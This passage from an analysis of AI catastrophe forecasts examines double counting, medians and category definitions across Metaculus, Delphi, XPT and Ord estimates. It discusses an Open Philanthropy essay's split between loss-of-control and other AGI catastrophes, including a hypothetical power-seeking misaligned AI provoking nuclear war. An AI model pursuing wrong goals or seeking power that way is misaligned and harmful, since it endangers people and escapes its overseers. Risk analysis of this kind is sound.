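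Nobody has to settle that to measure AI as a risk factor. The total risk includes every war and pandemic, however it is classified, so the relevant figure is how much the total changes between the two scenarios. The institute's summary gives the any-cause median only for rapid progress, where it is 15%. Dividing the 2% for AI by its 30% share suggests a total of about 7% with slow progress, but this is a rough estimate because dividing a median by a median share doesn't necessarily give the median total. The exact slow-progress total matters because it determines how much total risk rises, whereas AI-related risk rises by 8 percentage points, from 2% to 10%, in every row of the table.

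| Any-cause risk with slow progress | Rise in the total with rapid progress | Change in other risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 points | 2 points higher |
| 7% | 8 points | None |
| 10% | 5 points | 3 points lower |

In the first row, rapid progress also adds two points of risk that panellists do not label AI-related, perhaps from wars over jobs or trade. In the last row, AI might be preventing some other catastrophes, or panellists might be relabelling them as AI-related. For example, a war that would have happened in either world could count as AI-related only in the world where every army uses AI. The share of risk credited to AI would then rise without any increase in danger.

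Even the change in the total is not purely an effect of AI, because great-power rivalry could confound the comparison, as it could for the forecasts of democratic decline. The slow scenario also contains AI, so the comparison measures what faster progress adds and leaves out any risk from the AI that exists in both scenarios.

### Shares that add up to 150%

Metaculus has asked the Ragnarök question about other causes too, including nuclear war and biotechnology. One reader noticed that the answers added up to 150% and suspected that forecasters were counting some catastrophes twice, once under AI and again under nuclear war or biotechnology. In another snapshot, seven answers added up to 132%: AI 34%, nuclear war 30%, biotechnology 27%, natural pandemics 11%, climate change or geoengineering 6%, nanotechnology 3% and anything else 21%.

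Shares based on a but-for test can add up to more than 100% without error, because one catastrophe can have several necessary causes. But these questions are about the principal cause, and a catastrophe normally has only one. If overlap explained the whole excess and no catastrophe was counted under more than two headings, a sum of 150% would mean that half of all global catastrophes had two principal causes.

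Some forecasters probably did ignore the word "principally". But the sum could exceed 100% even if nobody counted the same catastrophe under two causes, because each question attracts its own forecasters, who answer at different times. Someone who answers only the AI question may be unusually worried about AI, and doesn't have to lower the share for any other danger. Readers therefore can't treat the answers as shares of one total, or use the excess to work out how often forecasters expect AI and nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe together.

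### Eighteen risks above 10%

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The 272 panelists gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030. They judged that several of these would stay at 10% or more even after pragmatic efforts to reduce them.

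The 18 probabilities add up to more than 180%, so the sum can't be a probability. It might be the expected number of catastrophic outcomes if each were a separate event, but they may overlap. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists among its examples dangerous capabilities that people use in weapons or cyberattacks, so one AI-assisted cyberattack could belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks".

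Suppose that each of the 18 risks has a probability of exactly 10%. If all of them referred to the same possible disaster, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 10%. If they were independent, it would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%.

The published probabilities add up to more than 100%, so at least two of the events must be able to happen together. The figures are consistent with both 10% and 85%, and a government would respond very differently to each.

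The question's wording and the averaging of the answers add to the uncertainty. According to MIT FutureTech, the question was how likely each level of harm was "to occur from" a given risk if organisations and governments continued their existing practices. Experts could take "occur from" to mean that AI must be necessary for the harm, or only involved in it. They divided 100 points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, and the researchers averaged the results. An average of 10 points for a level could mean that every expert gave it 10, or that one in ten gave it 100 and the others gave it none.

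The study's threshold, with examples of more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, is much lower than the one for a global catastrophe. Its results are therefore consistent with those of the institute's panel, whose median expert gave at most a 1% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2030. The money threshold also needs its own rule for which losses count as caused by AI. When the Chinese company DeepSeek's AI model attracted worldwide attention in early 2025, technology shares lost about $1 trillion in value. That drop would have met the threshold if the forecasting question counted falling share prices as damage from AI.

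### Parts that add up to less than the total

The 2022 tournament produced the opposite pattern. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, lists the median superforecaster's estimates for 2100, where extinction means a population below 5,000.

| Cause | Global catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Natural and engineered pathogens | 1.8% | 0.012% |
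| Other natural dangers | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Sum of the parts | 7.98% | 0.47% |
| Separate estimate of the total | 9.05% | 1% |

The tournament's definitions allowed these forecasters to count the same risk twice, because a nuclear war that AI provoked could have both nuclear weapons and AI as a proximate cause. The list also leaves out some dangers, such as climate change and technologies nobody has invented yet. If there was no overlap, the unlisted dangers account for the missing 1.07 percentage points of catastrophic risk. If one point of risk appears under both AI and nuclear weapons, the four causes together cover only 6.98%, and the unlisted dangers account for 2.07 points. The forecasts for the four causes add up to 7.98% in both cases, so their sum can't show whether the forecasters avoided double counting.

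Medians can also create a gap when every forecaster is consistent. Imagine three people who consider only AI and nuclear war, with no overlap:

| Forecaster | AI | Nuclear war | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| Second | 1% | 9% | 10% |
| Third | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 10% |

The medians for the two causes add up to 2%, but the median total is 10%, even though nobody has left anything out. Real forecasters disagree at least as much as these three, so the tournament's gap may be weak evidence of what they expected to happen. The pathogen figures came from a separate survey after the tournament that not everyone answered, which could also have widened the gap.

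Adding up the specialists' figures would be worse. The median AI expert gave 12% for an AI catastrophe, and the median expert in biological risk gave 3% for an engineered pathogen and 0.85% for a natural one. These three figures alone add up to well over the superforecasters' total, mainly because each group worries more about its own subject.

The biologists' forecasts also seem inconsistent. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* compares their 3% estimate for a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen by 2100 with their forecasts of bioweapon attacks that kill more than 100,000 people by 2050. Their median forecast was zero attacks, both for states and for non-state actors. The different dates may explain this, and only seven of the experts completed the final survey. Another suggested explanation is that some of them were thinking of an AI that deliberately releases a pathogen, and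 assumed that an AI would not count as a "non-state actor". They would then have included such an attack in their estimate for engineered pathogens but in neither bioweapon forecast.

### Where would Ord put an AI-enabled pandemic?

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120 as 1 in 10 from "unaligned artificial intelligence" and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. The word "unaligned" limits the first category to systems that pursue the wrong goals. If such a system killed humanity with a virus, most readers would put the catastrophe under AI, because the system chose to use the virus as a weapon.

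An existential version of the pandemic case fits better under Ord's "engineered pandemics" than under his "unaligned AI", because the model did what its users wanted and its goals were not the problem in the usual sense. But a model that helps terrorists against its developer's wishes is arguably unaligned too. Ord's labels don't settle this, since one describes a faulty agent and the other a weapon.

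Suppose that AI were necessary for three-quarters of the engineered pandemics, as in the pandemic case, and that Ord's two categories do not overlap. AI would then be a but-for cause of all the catastrophes in his AI category, which he puts at 1 in 10, and of another 2.5 percentage points from engineered pandemics, or 12.5% in total. The 1 in 10 figure would therefore understate the whole risk from AI. But adding 12.5% to the 3.3% for engineered pandemics would overstate the combined risk, because the resulting 15.8% counts the 2.5 points twice. The combined risk is about 13.3%.

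### A rule for mixed cases

Few forecasters say how they count a catastrophe that fits two categories. One exception is *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a 2023 essay entered in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. The essay assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any economically valuable cognitive task as well as a human professional, arrives by 2070. It classifies the resulting catastrophes by whether humans have lost control of an AI system and whether civilisation can recover.

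| Outcome | Loss of control | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable | 3.3% | 10.9% | 14.3% |
| Existential | 5.7% | 6.0% | 11.7% |
| Total | 9.1% | 16.9% | 26.0% |

Small differences in the totals come from rounding. The 26% is based on two Metaculus forecasts from May 2023: a 38% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100, and a 46% chance that such a catastrophe would be due to AI. Multiplying them gives about 17%. The essay then divides by 65%, its estimate of the chance of AGI by 2070. This step assumes that AI causes no global catastrophe in futures without AGI by then. The split between the columns comes from the essay's own judgments about sixteen scenarios, which differ in how intense competition is, how fast AI improves, whether one system or several dominate, and whether the systems' goals match their operators'.

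The essay's example of a mixed case is an AI with the wrong goals that seeks power, damages people's ability to agree on facts and so causes a nuclear war. The essay classifies the whole event as loss of control. This rule prevents double counting, so the 5.7% and the 6.0% can be added.

Under this rule, the invented pandemic belongs under "other", because terrorists used a system that people still controlled. The famine does too, at least to the extent that distrust caused it. The war is harder to classify, because the essay lists rapid, unintentional escalation through automated military decisions as loss of control, but a general increase in the risk of nuclear war as "other". The automated cyber exchange fits the first description and the president's deliberate order fits the second, so the whole war counts as loss of control under the rule for mixed cases.

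Someone who reads 5.7% as the risk of an AI takeover will overestimate that risk, because the figure includes wars that people fight with their own weapons. Someone who wants to know how much risk better nuclear procedures could remove can't work it out from the two columns, because each includes part of that risk without listing it separately. If mixed cases made up one percentage point of the 5.7%, moving them to "other" would change the split to 4.7% and 7.0% without changing what anyone expects to happen. A third column for mixed cases would solve the problem, but forecasters would have to make more estimates.

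The rule does not undermine the essay's recommendation that Open Philanthropy also fund work on dangers other than loss of control, because moving mixed cases out of the first column could only enlarge the second. A commenter objected on more practical grounds that early detection, quarantine and vaccines work against a pandemic whether or not AI helped cause it, so existing biosecurity programmes may already cover much of the second column.

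The essay's starting figure is a weaker point. Metaculus forecasters were estimating the chance of catastrophes that result "principally" from AI, while the essay's second column includes nuclear wars that AI only makes more likely. If the forecasters left those wars out, the 26% is too low and the essay has divided a total that excludes some of the events it sorts. The total is also out of date. Replacing only the 46% with the June 2026 figure of 25% would reduce the two existential estimates to about 3.2% and 3.4%.
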